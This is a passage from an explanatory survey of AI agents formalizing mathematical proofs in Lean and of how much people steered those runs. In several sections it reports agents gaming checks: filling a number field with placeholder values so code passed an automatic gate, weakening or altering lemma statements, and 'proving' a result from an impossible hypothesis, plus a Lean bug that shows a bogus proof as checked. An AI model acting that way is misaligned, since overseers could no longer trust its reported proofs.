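| Before | People write the goal theorem in one line of Lean |
| Before | Mathematicians publish the proof that Claude follows |
| Before | Volunteers and researchers write Mathlib, and two human projects supply the originals of 106 files |
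| During | Peng sends messages about priorities, and people offer encouragement |
| During | A human reviewer comments on the treatment of Mazur's work |
| After | The team rebuilds the proof and runs independent checks |

The claim is accurate if it means that nobody at Anthropic wrote a new definition, lemma or proof for the agents. In that respect the run differs from Gauss's work on the strong prime number theorem, where people wrote a detailed blueprint and split up steps that were too hard. Claude started from a text for mathematicians, which leaves out many steps, and its agents split up the hard steps themselves.

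But they did have part of a blueprint. The opening of the proof follows the one that Kevin Buzzard's group at Imperial College London had written for its own formalization. All 106 adapted files come from that group's project or from an earlier Lean proof of the theorem for regular primes, though Anthropic does not say how many came from each. They make up less than 0.2% of the roughly 60,000 files in the finished proof, but that percentage probably understates their value, because some of them contain machinery for modularity lifting, one of the deepest parts of the argument. Anthropic credits both projects. It does not say whether a person or Claude chose the exposition by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor, which the rest of the proof follows.

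Anthropic quotes two messages that Peng sent during the run: "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority" and "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". It gives them as examples of "occasional high-level instructions" and doesn't say how many such instructions there were, although The Next Web reported them under the heading "Human input was two sentences".

The first message contains a mathematical judgment, though neither contains a proof. The Jacobian of a curve is a larger geometric object whose points can be added together. Over the complex numbers, it can be built by dividing a space by a lattice. Mazur's and Ribet's arguments both need the Jacobian as a "scheme", a more algebraic version that also makes sense modulo a prime. To say that this version deserved priority, Peng had to know that it was missing and that a lot depended on it, or at least to have read this in the agents'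 plan. A supervisor who gives a doctoral student advice like that has helped with the mathematics, even if the student writes every line.

Peng's message about Mazur may have directed the agents' work. When the platform marked a key part of Mazur's argument proved on the evening of Day 5, one agent called it "the milestone the whole day was about", and another said the night's work had aimed at it. If Peng sent the message that day or shortly before, he probably set that goal. This would also help explain why the agents finished so far ahead of their estimate, since more of them would have been working on it. Anthropic doesn't date the message, so this is only a guess.

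The reviewer's remark concerned which of Mazur's arguments the proof had used. People usually cite a 1978 paper for this step, but the reviewer had noticed that the agents' proof didn't follow it. At 2:51 am on Day 6, about five hours after that part was complete, an agent reread the statements and agreed that the proof followed a 1977 paper. As far as the excerpt shows, the remark didn't change the proof. But it does mean that someone who knew the subject well was reading the agents' work and discussing it with them during the run.

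The agents therefore received some human input during the eleven days. If the reviewer made the remark that night, the longest stretch without human input was at most about six days, from the evening of Day 5 to the end. Peng's messages would shorten it further, perhaps to a day or less. The agents also wrote regular updates for the people following the project, who could have stepped in at any time.

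### What have outsiders found?

Buzzard, who had been working on the same theorem since 2024, has been the most useful outside reader. Anthropic showed him the proof before the announcement. According to The Next Web, he was at a music festival when a stranger emailed him about it, and he assumed the sender was a crank. On the day of the announcement, he congratulated Anthropic in *FLT*, a 2026 post on his blog Xena.

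Buzzard confirms that the proof takes the older route through Langlands–Tunnell and Ribet. His own project follows a modern variant, which Richard Taylor planned in discussions with him, according to Imperial College London's *Fermat's Last Theorem*. So although Claude drew on Buzzard's work, it did not complete his project the way Gauss completed the sphere packing project. Buzzard's grant runs until September 2029, and he still plans to add modern number theory to Mathlib and to write a guide to the modern proof for human readers.

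The Next Web reports that Buzzard compiled the code himself, looked for signs of cheating, and thought it extremely unlikely that the agents had exploited a bug in Lean. Five days after the announcement, the security company Trail of Bits published a Lean bug in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). The bug makes Lean display a bogus proof of the theorem as checked, and the proof is short enough to fit in one screenshot.

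Buzzard also wondered whether Anthropic had spent more than his £1 million grant. The Next Web multiplied the six billion output tokens by the public price of a comparable model and got $300,000. That estimate leaves out input tokens, which far outnumbered output tokens in Ilin's plasma project. If the Fermat run cost as much per output token as Ilin's project would have at developer prices, the total would be over $3 million. This comparison is very rough because the models and prices differ, but it suggests $300,000 could be far too low. In a Hacker News thread that jlebar (2026) started, one commenter also asked how much Anthropic had spent on failed attempts. Anthropic has not published a figure.

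Buzzard's checks concern the finished proof and don't show how the agents produced it. In their survey, Jiang and colleagues distinguish rebuilding a formal proof from rerunning the process that led to it. Anyone with a large enough computer can rebuild this proof from the public repository, but only Anthropic could rerun the process, because the agents used an internal research model. A complete, dated list of the messages people sent would be an easier way to find out how much they steered the run, but neither of Anthropic's accounts includes one.

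## What happens when the proof being formalized was itself found by AI?

In the Fermat run, Claude followed a 1995 text that number theorists had been able to check for three decades. If an agent couldn't prove a step, the fault was almost certainly in its Lean statement or its attempt. A system that formalizes an AI-found proof can't assume this, because no referee has read the proof and perhaps nobody understands it well enough to answer questions about it. If the system can't prove a step, the step may be false or just hard to formalize.

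AI systems had already formalized AI-found proofs on a small scale. Aristotle repaired one of its own olympiad arguments while formalizing it, and Ilin's plasma project began with a proof by Gemini DeepThink, which Ilin checked by hand before it was formalized. In 2026, AI systems also formalized AI-found answers to open research questions.

### A counterexample found in 45 minutes

*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, by a group based mainly at Peking University, describes two systems. Rethlas looks for proofs in ordinary mathematical language, and Archon turns them into Lean. In April 2026 the group reported using them on a question that D. D. Anderson posed in 2014.

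The question is about rings, which are systems of numbers or other objects that one can add, subtract and multiply. One example is the ring of fractions with odd denominators. The multiples of 2 in this ring form an ideal, meaning that adding two of them, or multiplying one by anything in the ring, gives another. The multiples of 4, 8, 16 and so on form smaller and smaller ideals, and only 0 is in all of them. The multiples of 2 contain every ideal except the whole ring, and a ring with one such largest ideal is called local.

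In a local ring, *m* denotes the largest proper ideal and *m*ᵏ its *k*-th power, which in the example is the multiples of 2ᵏ. The ring is quasi-complete if, for every decreasing sequence of ideals *A*₁, *A*₂, ... and every *k*, some *A*ₛ lies inside (⋂*A*ₙ) + *m*ᵏ, where ⋂*A*ₙ is the set of elements common to all the ideals. It is weakly quasi-complete if this holds for sequences whose ideals have only 0 in common. Anderson asked whether weakly quasi-complete implies quasi-complete for Noetherian local rings, in which finitely many elements generate each ideal.

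Rethlas answered no, after about 45 minutes. It consists of one agent that writes proofs and one that checks them, both running on GPT-5.4, with a search engine for about 13.6 million mathematical statements. While two of its first three plans were failing, it came across a 2006 theorem by Jensen that has no obvious connection with the question. The proof it built on this theorem goes roughly as follows:

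- Let *T* be the ring of power series in *x*, *y* and *z*, with the rule *x*² = *yz*. Factorization in *T* is not unique, because *x* · *x* and *y* · *z* are the same element.
- Jensen's theorem gives a smaller ring *A* inside *T* that does have unique factorization. *T* fills in the limits missing from *A*, much as the real numbers fill the gaps between fractions. Every nonzero prime ideal of *T* also contains a nonzero element of *A*, and by a result of Farley's this makes *A* weakly quasi-complete.
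- Let *Q* be the prime ideal of *T* that *x* and *y* generate. No single element generates *Q*. But because *A* has unique factorization, the part of *Q* inside *A* consists of the multiples of one element, *a*.
- Now set *a* equal to 0 in *A*. When the missing limits are filled in, the new ring has two nonzero elements whose product is 0. A theorem of Anderson's then shows that it is not weakly quasi-complete.
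- Another of Anderson's theorems says that this cannot happen if *A* is quasi-complete. So *A* has the weak property and not the full one.

### From that proof to 19,448 lines of Lean

Archon's formalization has 19,448 lines in 42 files. About 15,000 of those lines construct Jensen's ring *A*, which Rethlas's proof gets by citing a theorem. So roughly three quarters of the code formalizes mathematics that people had already published, in Jensen's paper and two earlier ones by Heitmann and Loepp. AI's discovery was the idea of applying Jensen's theorem to this question. Because most of the code formalizes human mathematics, the run was more like the Fermat run than one might expect for a proof found by AI.

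Archon still had to fill gaps in Rethlas's proof. The proof replaces *x*, *y* and *z* with *uv*, *u*² and *v*², which respects the rule because (*uv*)² = *u*² · *v*². But the proof doesn't show that different elements of *T* always become different series in *u* and *v*, so Archon supplied a coefficient-by-coefficient argument for this.

Another claim in the proof is that *T* has no more elements than there are complex numbers. Each element of *T* comes from an infinite list of complex coefficients. Some infinite sets have fewer members than there are infinite lists of those members, but there are exactly as many infinite lists of complex numbers as there are complex numbers, because (2^ℵ₀)^ℵ₀ = 2^ℵ₀, where ℵ₀ is the size of the set of whole numbers. Archon found the Mathlib lemma it needed for this step.

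The published papers had gaps too. They build *A* by enlarging a ring step by step, continuing past infinitely many steps, and leave the bookkeeping to the reader. Archon first tried to avoid this construction with Zorn's lemma, which guarantees that a largest ring of some kind exists but gives no control over the intermediate stages. Archon also treated every set smaller than the set of real numbers as countable, meaning that its members can be listed as first, second, third and so on. This assumption is the continuum hypothesis, which the usual axioms of mathematics don't prove.

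Neither mistake came from the papers. Lean hadn't accepted anything false, but Archon could not prove the steps that came next. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* reports that Archon traced the failure to these two mistakes without human guidance and rewrote the construction over several sessions, restructuring files that depended on one another. Archon revised its own plan, whereas a person revised the plan when Gauss got stuck on the strong prime number theorem. The only account of Archon's revision is its developers' summary.

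The group had designed Archon with this sort of trouble in mind. In earlier tests, an agent with many failed attempts in its working memory became more likely to give up on a hard lemma. So one agent plans with a fresh memory while another writes the Lean code. A third checks the logs of recent sessions for signs that the work has stalled.

### Was supplying the papers the only human input?

The group calls the run "fully autonomous" and reports one human intervention, in which people downloaded paywalled papers that Archon couldn't access and put them in the project's folder. This needed no mathematical judgement, but it may have mattered a lot. If Jensen's paper was among them, people gave Archon the paper that most of its code is based on.

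The same paper mentions other human input. Experts prepare references at the start of a project, with help from the agents. A person also reviewed the 30 lines of Lean that contain the two definitions and the final theorem, and people chose the question. "Nobody supplied mathematics during the run" is still an impressive claim, and it would therefore be more accurate than "fully autonomous".

Before this run, the group had tested Archon on two proofs that OpenAI's models wrote for problems in FirstProof, a set of research questions. A mathematician read the progress reports for about twenty minutes a day. Archon finished Problem 6 without mathematical help in about 30 hours, for about $750. Problem 4 took about 50 hours and cost about $1,200. Archon got stuck on a claim about the roots of a polynomial and kept trying methods from complex analysis that Mathlib lacks.

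The mathematician then sent a single sentence: "Use Vieta's formulas." These formulas express a polynomial's coefficients in terms of its roots. For example, *x*² − 5*x* + 6 has roots 2 and 3, which add up to 5 and multiply to 6. Archon completed the step within an hour.

### Two branches, with and without a human plan

The group also tried to measure how much human help speeds Archon up. When three gaps remained in the Anderson project, all concerning unique factorization in one ring, the group made two copies. A person gave Archon a written plan for the missing proof in one copy, while Archon continued alone in the other.

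Archon finished in one session of 2 hours and 12 minutes with the plan, but needed two sessions totaling 3 hours and 43 minutes without it, about 70% longer. The plan's main idea was to use Krull domains, a type of ring that Mathlib doesn't define. Archon instead kept the approach it was already using, a criterion of Kaplansky's that needs only a prime element in every nonzero prime ideal. It took a few intermediate observations from the plan, and the group credits these with the faster finish.

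That may be right, but one pair of runs can't show it, because the same agent can take quite different times on the same task. If unaided runs were equally likely to take any length of time from 1.5 to 5 hours, two of them would differ by at least 91 minutes, the gap seen here, in about a third of cases. Nobody knows the real spread because the group ran each branch only once.

The comparison also leaves out the time spent writing the plan, which has seven steps and a supporting lemma and could easily take a mathematician more than 91 minutes. Repeating the experiment perhaps ten times per branch, at several points in a project, would be useful to groups that design their systems for people to steer. The two branches do show that Archon could finish this part without the plan.

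### What did people do in the Navier–Stokes project?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) announced that it can. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches, while the total energy stays finite.

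The announcement confirms the figures that Jiang and colleagues reported: about 88 hours to find the proof, 17 more for the Lean work, and on the order of 10,000 agents running at once. It also describes what people did, at least until the Lean work began:

| Stage | People at OpenAI | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, 1 September | Chose the problems, and asked some groups of agents to prove that fluids stay smooth and others to prove that they don't | Began work on all the open Millennium Prize Problems and some easier ones |
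| Euler equations, which leave out viscosity | Included this as an easier problem | Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours |
| Navier–Stokes | Moved agents over from other problems, gave them the Euler solution, switched to a newer version of the model, and used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to merge the groups' best ideas into new prompts | Found the proof on 5 September |
| Lean | Not stated | GPT-6 Astra formalized and verified the proof in 17 hours |

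The 88 hours are counted from the launch of the first agents, not from the start of the concentrated effort on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI moved agents to that problem only after seeing the Euler solution, which took about 50 hours, so the concentrated effort could have lasted at most about 38 hours. The group that succeeded also received prompts built from other groups' results. The 88 hours were therefore not one unattended stretch. This is consistent with Quanta Magazine's description of the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

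The 17 hours of Lean work are harder to judge because OpenAI doesn't say how many agents took part, how much code they wrote or whether anyone helped them. OpenAI had published another set of AI-found proofs in August. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* said of those proofs that "we helped prepare the manuscripts and formalize the proofs in Lean", so staff may have helped in September too.

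GPT-6 Astra formalized a proof produced by an internal model that OpenAI calls "significantly more capable", so a system can apparently formalize a proof that it might not have been able to find. The announcement doesn't mention any errors or gaps discovered during formalization, so it is unclear whether Astra had to repair the argument or only translate it.

A Lean proof is especially valuable here because it can be checked even if nobody has understood the argument. But the Lean statement has to define a smooth force, finite energy and a solution of the equations, and a mistake in these definitions could cause a misformalization like the one in Ilin's plasma theorem. OpenAI doesn't say who wrote the statement or who compared it with the official problem. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, but included the caveat "if the result holds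 up to further scrutiny".

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had found a different result about the Euler equations in August, with the help of Anthropic's models. They also verified theirs in Lean, according to Scientific American. They accused OpenAI of using their ideas, which it denies. A Lean proof can't help settle this dispute over credit, because it doesn't record where an idea came from.

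### How many of the October manuscripts had Lean proofs?

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results came from one fixed procedure and used, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. A result on the Riemann zeta function was one of the exceptions, and people had edited its write-up.

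OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one agent answering one prompt. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the company didn't publish the prompts, and the mathematician Andrew Sutherland said people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model. Lean can't verify how much help the model had, because it only checks the proof itself.

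Two figures for how much of the work has Lean proofs appeared in October. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) counted 162 of the 722 manuscripts, or 22%. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* gave about 42% of the main results. Both figures probably describe the same files. If each family has one main result, 42% is about 156 main results, and most of the other manuscripts contain consequences or alternative proofs.

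OpenAI went on adding Lean code. By 12 November there were 290 theorems with code, according to a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog Xena that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on Mastodon. But for about 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960. The headline theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which the blog calls impressive but "not the headline result".

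The blog's author points out that OpenAI never claimed otherwise. OpenAI said only that some Lean code went with each paper, and the blogger suspects that it published before some formalizations were complete. Still, a reader who sees "formalized in Lean" beside a famous conjecture will probably assume that Lean has checked the conjecture. Leaving these cases out reduces the 290 to about 252, but that doesn't mean anyone has confirmed that all 252 statements are faithful.

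### What errors have come to light?

An internal audit at OpenAI found the best-known errors, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which relays a report by Retraction Watch. Within a day of the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on that manuscript. It also revised 14 more. A company representative said that OpenAI had released about half of the results without full verification.

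A complete Lean proof of the main theorem would have exposed a sign error that broke the argument. So the withdrawn papers probably had no such proof, though that isn't in the reports.

The manuscripts can be hard for outside readers to follow. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* reports that Melissa Lee, in an article for The Conversation, describes a senior colleague who looked up a problem he had long found interesting. He thought the paper was so unclear that he would have rejected it at once as a journal referee. This is one reader's opinion of one paper, but if experts can't follow the text, the Lean code may be the only part of a manuscript that anyone can check quickly.

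The code isn't easy to learn from either. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) compiled 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects and measured the proofs that Lean checks. An intermediate claim can shorten a proof if the proof uses it repeatedly. For example, if a fact takes ten steps to prove and is used three times, proving it once saves about twenty steps. Stating a fact separately makes the proof slightly longer if it is used only once.

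By this measure, 40% of OpenAI's proofs were longer with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% of Mathlib's. Aryal also estimated how much shorter each proof could be if every repeated piece were proved only once. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31% of the possible saving, compared with 73% for Mathlib's. Part of the difference comes from automated tactics, which generate long proofs. In proofs that use no automated tactics, the figures were 55% for OpenAI and 86% for Mathlib.

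## When can people step in during a run, and does it help?

Some systems let people step in only before a run starts or after it stops, while others let them interrupt an agent in the middle of a proof. Mistakes are easier to fix early, when little depends on them. But someone has to spot them first, and agents write Lean much faster than anyone can read it.

### LeanMarathon: nobody steps in until the run ends

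*LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that formalizes a whole research paper. People supply the paper and a list of theorems to prove, then leave the agents alone. If a run goes badly, people can change the harness and start another.

The group tested LeanMarathon on two 2026 papers that cover four Erdős problems. AI had helped find the proofs in both. Problem 164, for example, is about primitive sets, in which no number divides another. The primes are one such set. The sum of 1/(*a* log *a*) over all numbers *a* in a primitive set is never larger than the sum over the primes, which is about 1.64.

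LeanMarathon has four kinds of agent, all running on GPT-5.5 without web access:

- The **Blueprinter** reads the paper and writes a blueprint in a single Lean file. Each lemma has a Lean statement, the same statement in ordinary mathematical language, and a `sorry` for its proof.
- The **Target-Reviewer** compares the main Lean statements with the list that people supplied. It can report a mismatch but can't edit anything.
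- A **Worker** takes one lemma whose dependencies already have proofs. It checks that the statement makes sense, looks for a counterexample and then tries to prove it. It can add helper lemmas, but it can't change the Lean statement.
- The **Refiner** repairs the blueprint when another agent reports a fault. It has to decide whether the blueprint has departed from the paper or the paper itself has a gap.

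The work has two stages. In the first, the Target-Reviewer and the Refiner take turns until the reviewer finds no more mismatches. In the second, Workers attempt all the ready lemmas in parallel, and the Refiner then deals with any faults they report. These rounds repeat until no `sorry` remains.

Every change has to pass an automatic gate before it joins the shared file. The gate compiles the file and checks, for example, that every lemma leads to some later result. If it rejects one Worker's patch, the other Workers carry on. If the Refiner changes a statement and a finished proof no longer compiles, the Refiner replaces that whole proof with a `sorry`, and a Worker starts on the lemma again. A mistake therefore usually wastes the work on a lemma or a small group of lemmas instead of the whole run.

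All three runs reached their targets:

| | Problem 1051 | Problem 1196 | Problems 164 and 1217 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main theorems | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Rounds | 19 | 17 | 40 |
| Workers started | 58 | 33 | 111 |
| Agent time on the critical path | 11 h 38 min | 11 h 33 min | 40 h 43 min |
| Lines of Lean | 8,513 | 3,988 | 14,592, including the code for 1196 |
| Cost at developer prices | $257 | $189 | $624 |

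The critical path is the longest chain of work in which each step had to wait for the one before. The first run took about three days, but its critical path was under 12 hours, and waiting for the gate added at most about seven more. Zhang, Sun and colleagues don't explain the remaining time. If idle hours don't count, that run's unattended stretch was under a day. The run on Problems 164 and 1217 was much longer, with about 41 hours of agent work on its critical path and no human input during the run.

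In the run on Problem 1196, the Refiner worked backwards from a missing estimate, adding one deeper lemma per round. The argument it ended up with goes like this:

- The paper needs the bound −ζ′(1 + *u*)/ζ(1 + *u*) ≤ log 2/(2ᵘ − 1) for positive *u*.
- Let η(*s*) = 1 − 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ − ..., which equals (1 − 2^(1−*s*)) · ζ(*s*). Taking logarithms and differentiating at *s* = 1 + *u* gives η′/η = log 2/(2ᵘ − 1) + ζ′/ζ.
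- If η never decreases, the left side is at least 0, and the bound follows.
- To show that η never decreases, the agents built a probability argument about Gamma distributions. The paper covers it in one sentence, and Mathlib doesn't contain it.

Aristotle received the same paper and targets, and stopped at this step after more than 24 hours. On the other paper, it ran for over 40 hours in seven turns and left two `sorry`s. Little else documents Aristotle's work on whole papers, so these figures are useful. They don't show that LeanMarathon's harness caused the difference in results, because the two systems also use different models.

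A Worker also found a gap in the published proof of a more general version of Problem 1051. The proof uses an index *R* and the last index *P* before it at which *a*ₙ is smaller than *e*ⁿ. It then relies on *a*ₙ being at least *e*ⁿ from *P* + 1 to *R* + 1, but this can fail at *R*. The Refiner fixed the gap without human help by allowing *P* to equal *R*.

### The run that people couldn't rescue

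An earlier version of LeanMarathon did much worse on the same paper. In about twelve days, it restarted its blueprint roughly eight times and proved none of the four main theorems. Its Refiner had no access to the paper, so when the proof of a lemma stalled, the Refiner introduced mathematics that the paper never used.

People could watch this happening on GitHub, and they eventually launched two repair attempts with access to the paper. These attempts correctly identified where the blueprint had gone wrong, but by then too much code depended on the invented mathematics, so the team redesigned the harness and started over. If someone had compared the blueprint with the paper in the first few days, the team might have saved most of that time.

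The redesign let the Refiner read the paper and no longer allowed Workers to give up on a lemma because its proof would be too long. Zhang, Sun and colleagues conclude that both changes were necessary, but they never tested either one alone. Only 14 of the 137 fault reports in the failed run cited the length limit, so access to the paper probably mattered more. After reading the Workers' logs, the team also limited Lean's automatic proof search, which could be a third difference.

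The redesigned version has failed too. The team gave it OpenAI's disproof of an Erdős conjecture about distances between points. The disproof relies on number theory that Mathlib mostly lacks, so the agents defined a number field as a dummy record and filled in the key step with placeholder values. The code passed the gate, but the run then got stuck because later steps needed the real objects. A mathematician reading the definitions would probably have noticed the problem much sooner.

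### Helping between sessions, or directing throughout

*Numina-Lean-Agent* describes a system in which experts write hints and edit the blueprint between the agent's sessions. In its main test of collaboration, one of the two human experts had written the paper they were formalizing, on Brascamp–Lieb inequalities, so the hints came from someone who knew the argument unusually well. The agent also questioned some statements on its own while trying to prove them. Without a record of the hints, it is hard to tell how much they contributed.

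*A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation* (Miller, 2026) describes the human's role in more detail. Joseph Miller, a mathematician at Stanford and MIT, worked with Claude Code in interactive sessions. The agent wrote the Lean, while Miller chose the definitions, decided how to split hard theorems, and stopped approaches that weren't working.

The Vlasov equation describes the average behaviour of a huge number of particles that attract or repel one another. The code defines a solution by testing the equation against smooth functions that are zero outside a bounded region. The first version made the same mistake as Ilin's plasma theorem and required these functions to be analytic instead of smooth. An analytic function that is zero on a whole region is zero everywhere, so the only test function left was the zero function. Every candidate solution therefore passed,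 and Lean reported no errors.

Miller noticed the problem when he read the definition, and corrected it in twelve places. In the plasma project, it became known only after the announcement.

Miller's other important decision concerned a theorem of Dobrushin's, which says that two solutions that start close together can't separate too fast. The distance between two distributions is the least work it takes to rearrange one into the other, where work is mass times distance moved. The proof seemed to need a cheapest rearrangement, and Mathlib had no theorem that one exists. Miller went back to Dobrushin's own argument, which avoids this:

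- Choose any rearrangement of the starting distributions, and let *Q*₀ be its cost. This pairs points of one distribution with points of the other.
- Let both points of each pair move according to their own solutions. At time *t* the pairs still describe a rearrangement, with some cost *Q*ₜ, so the distance between the solutions is at most *Q*ₜ.
- The force changes gradually from place to place, which gives *Q*ₜ ≤ *Q*₀ · exp(*Ct*) for a constant *C*.
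- Some rearrangements have a cost *Q*₀ as close to the starting distance as one likes. So the distance at time *t* is at most exp(*Ct*) times the starting distance.

Miller's direction didn't always save time. For another theorem, the first approach he assigned ran into technical trouble in Lean. He then had to reject a shortcut because it needed a result that Mathlib had only in too narrow a version. The third approach worked, and the agent carried it out in about 25 commits (saved sets of changes).

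The main theorems took about a week and the whole project about a month. About one in seven of its 362 commits recorded lessons for the agent to follow later, so some of Miller's corrections continued to guide the agent. But this is only one project, and Miller says its speed depended on his knowing both the mathematics and Lean.

People also intervened often in the economics project behind *EconCSLib*, sending over 2,000 prompts in about 30 sessions (roughly 70 per session) between 23 April and 6 June 2026. According to the project's account, people matter most when informal mathematics is turned into a formal statement, although Codex wrote the first draft of that account from its own logs.

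### Did 81.7% of mathematicians ask for control?

Patel, Arturi and colleagues (2026), in *Lea*, argue that most systems leave mathematicians out while the agents are working. They cite a survey in which 81.7% of students and researchers preferred full or partial human control of formalization.

The figure comes from a survey in *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (Collins, Frieder and colleagues, 2026). They ran it in October and November 2025, recruiting people through X, mathematics mailing lists and teachers of Lean courses. Forty people responded. The researchers dropped nine who had no formalization experience or gave no substantial answers, and 27 of the other 31 gave a usable answer to the relevant question.

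Those 27 described in their own words how they would like to work in future, and the researchers categorized their answers. Four (14.8%) never wanted to use AI, and 18 (66.7%) wanted to keep high-level creative or strategic control. Together they make up 22 of the 27 (81.5%), so the published figure of 81.7% seems to be a small error.

About 70% of the respondents wanted AI to take over core parts of formalization. Someone who wants "high-level control" may be happy to choose the theorem and the definitions, then leave the agent alone for a week. The survey also came before coding agents such as Claude Code became widely popular, so many respondents may have been picturing chatbots and autocomplete. It is fair evidence that this small group wanted some control, but it doesn't show whether they wanted to interrupt runs.

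### Lea: stepping in while the agent works

Lea is designed to let a mathematician step in during a run by editing the proof, rewriting part of the blueprint, refusing an agent's request to use a tool, or sending new instructions. The agent takes the change into account in its next steps. One of Lea's two interfaces formalizes theorems that an author marks in a LaTeX document. In that interface, only a person can label a result "audited", and the label disappears if the statement or any code it depends on changes.

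Patel and colleagues tested Lea on an identity about partitions, which are ways of writing a number as a sum. Draw the partition 5 + 4 + 2 + 1 of 12 as rows of squares:

```
■ ■ □ □ □
■ ■ □ □
□ □
□
```

The largest square that fits in the top left corner, the Durfee square, has side 2. The partition 3 + 2 is to its right, and 2 + 1 is below it. Splitting every partition this way gives a formula for the number of partitions of *n*, as a sum over the possible sides of the square. For *n* = 4, four partitions have a square of side 1 and one (2 + 2) has a square of side 2, for a total of five.

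A mathematician explained this outline in chat messages, and Lea produced a complete Lean proof over three sessions. Most of the mathematician's 28 messages confirmed a definition or approach that the agent had proposed. Only one problem needed a substantive correction. Near the end, a helper agent had proved a trivial restatement of an earlier lemma instead of the result it was assigned.

Human intervention caught a mistake, but nobody knows whether another agent would have caught it later. The 27 or so other messages may have reassured the agent or made no difference. The case study doesn't give the length of the sessions.

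### Numina Fuse and the Kakeya conjecture

Numina Fuse started with the opposite problem to Lea's. Its developers built it around human review, but the reviewers couldn't keep up. *Numina Fuse* (Asher, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the design changed between March and September 2026. At first, agents worked through fixed stages and people did the final check. By the end, an agent called the orchestrator assigned work to other agents and could continue for hours after the user had closed the browser. The user can still message it at any time, and a person has to approve work before it joins the main version.

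A team used Fuse from May to early September to formalize the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions. A Kakeya set contains a line segment of length 1 in every direction. Some Kakeya sets have no volume, but according to the theorem, even these have dimension three by a finer measure based on how efficiently tiny balls can cover the set.

According to Asher and colleagues, the human interventions that mattered most were corrections to statements. In one case, an agent couldn't prove a lemma and replaced its statement with a stronger, unprovable one. A mathematician caught the change in review. People also found three similar errors, including a hypothesis that nothing could satisfy, but only after the agents had written them into the project.

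Help with individual proofs seems to have mattered less. When the Fuse developers gave seven models 52 lemmas from finished projects, each model solved at least 45. The cheapest model cost about 4 cents per solved lemma and the most expensive about 53 cents.

From 26 August to 7 September, one researcher finished the project outside Fuse, directing Claude Code as it ran agents in parallel with a reviewer agent. Claude Fable 5.1 found errors that earlier reviews had missed. One proposition required a family of tubes to exactly fill a plank, which can never happen, and an agent had "proved" the proposition by using that impossible requirement.

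The final theorem still relied on one large estimate as a hypothesis. A separate team from Nankai University and ByteDance Seed had formalized that estimate. The released version combines the two, so it has no unproved hypothesis. It contains about 650,000 lines.

Asher and colleagues think unmonitored agents overtook human-guided ones during the last two weeks. They may be right, but by then the agents had a newer model, most of the definitions and main statements were already in place, and the researcher was still directing them.

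The speed figures are uncertain too. The final phase added about 592,000 lines in 12 days, but roughly 35% of them came from other branches of the project. That leaves about 385,000 new lines, while the paper reports at most 288,000. Either way, the agents wrote at least 24,000 new lines a day. The paper compares this with about 10,000 a day for Fuse, which was working on a different task, a benchmark.

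### How complete is the geometrization proof?

In October 2026, another group reported a formalization of Thurston's geometrization conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that one can cut any closed, oriented three-dimensional space into pieces that each have one of eight standard geometries. The Poincaré conjecture is a special case, and Perelman proved both.

In *A Lean Formalization of the Hamilton–Perelman Proof of Thurston's Geometrization Conjecture*, Liao, Qin and colleagues (2026) had one agent write code in each round and another, GPT-6 Astra, check it for errors and for progress against the plan. They chose the coding model from five options, based on how fast each was generating text. The human authors take responsibility for the theorem statements and for the claim that the proof is verified. The paper doesn't record how often they stepped in or how long the agents ran.

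The proof appears to be complete. Liao and colleagues report that the whole library compiles and that the main theorem uses only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a `sorry`. The theorem takes a space as its input and assumes no unproved estimate about it.

However, the authors ran these checks themselves. The release is version 0.1.5, labelled a preview, and they say a fuller account of the mathematics will follow. The statement also depends on many specialized definitions, including one for what it means to have a Thurston geometry. If one of those were too weak, Lean could accept a proof of something much easier than geometrization. The agents also started with more than Mathlib, because the project builds on a formalization of the Poincaré conjecture by four of the same authors. That formalization is a separate project from the one with the two-week main phase.

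### Does stepping in help?

The strongest argument for intervention is that people can correct faulty definitions. Miller's correction took one careful reading, and without it his theorems would have been about an equation that everything satisfies. The errors in the Kakeya project suggest that such mistakes are common and that people can find them.

Human review is valuable, but it misses some errors, and agents can also find bad statements. Lean defines the sum of a divergent series as 0, so LeanMarathon's first version of Problem 1196 held even for sums that were actually infinite. Its agents noticed and added the missing condition. Fable 5.1 also found errors in the Kakeya statements that people had overlooked.

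The main argument for leaving runs alone is that people can't read as fast as the agents write. Someone reading 10,000 lines a day, which is very fast, would need 65 days to read the Kakeya proof. During its 12-day final phase, the project grew by about 49,000 lines a day. If the agents had waited for this reader, that phase would have taken about two months.

But Asher and colleagues suggest dropping routine human checks of intermediate lemmas and concentrating on definitions, main theorems and the final release. That seems right, especially if people read the definitions before the agents build on them. Asher and colleagues also expect separate blueprints to be replaced by a graph of Lean statements, as on Prove2Me.

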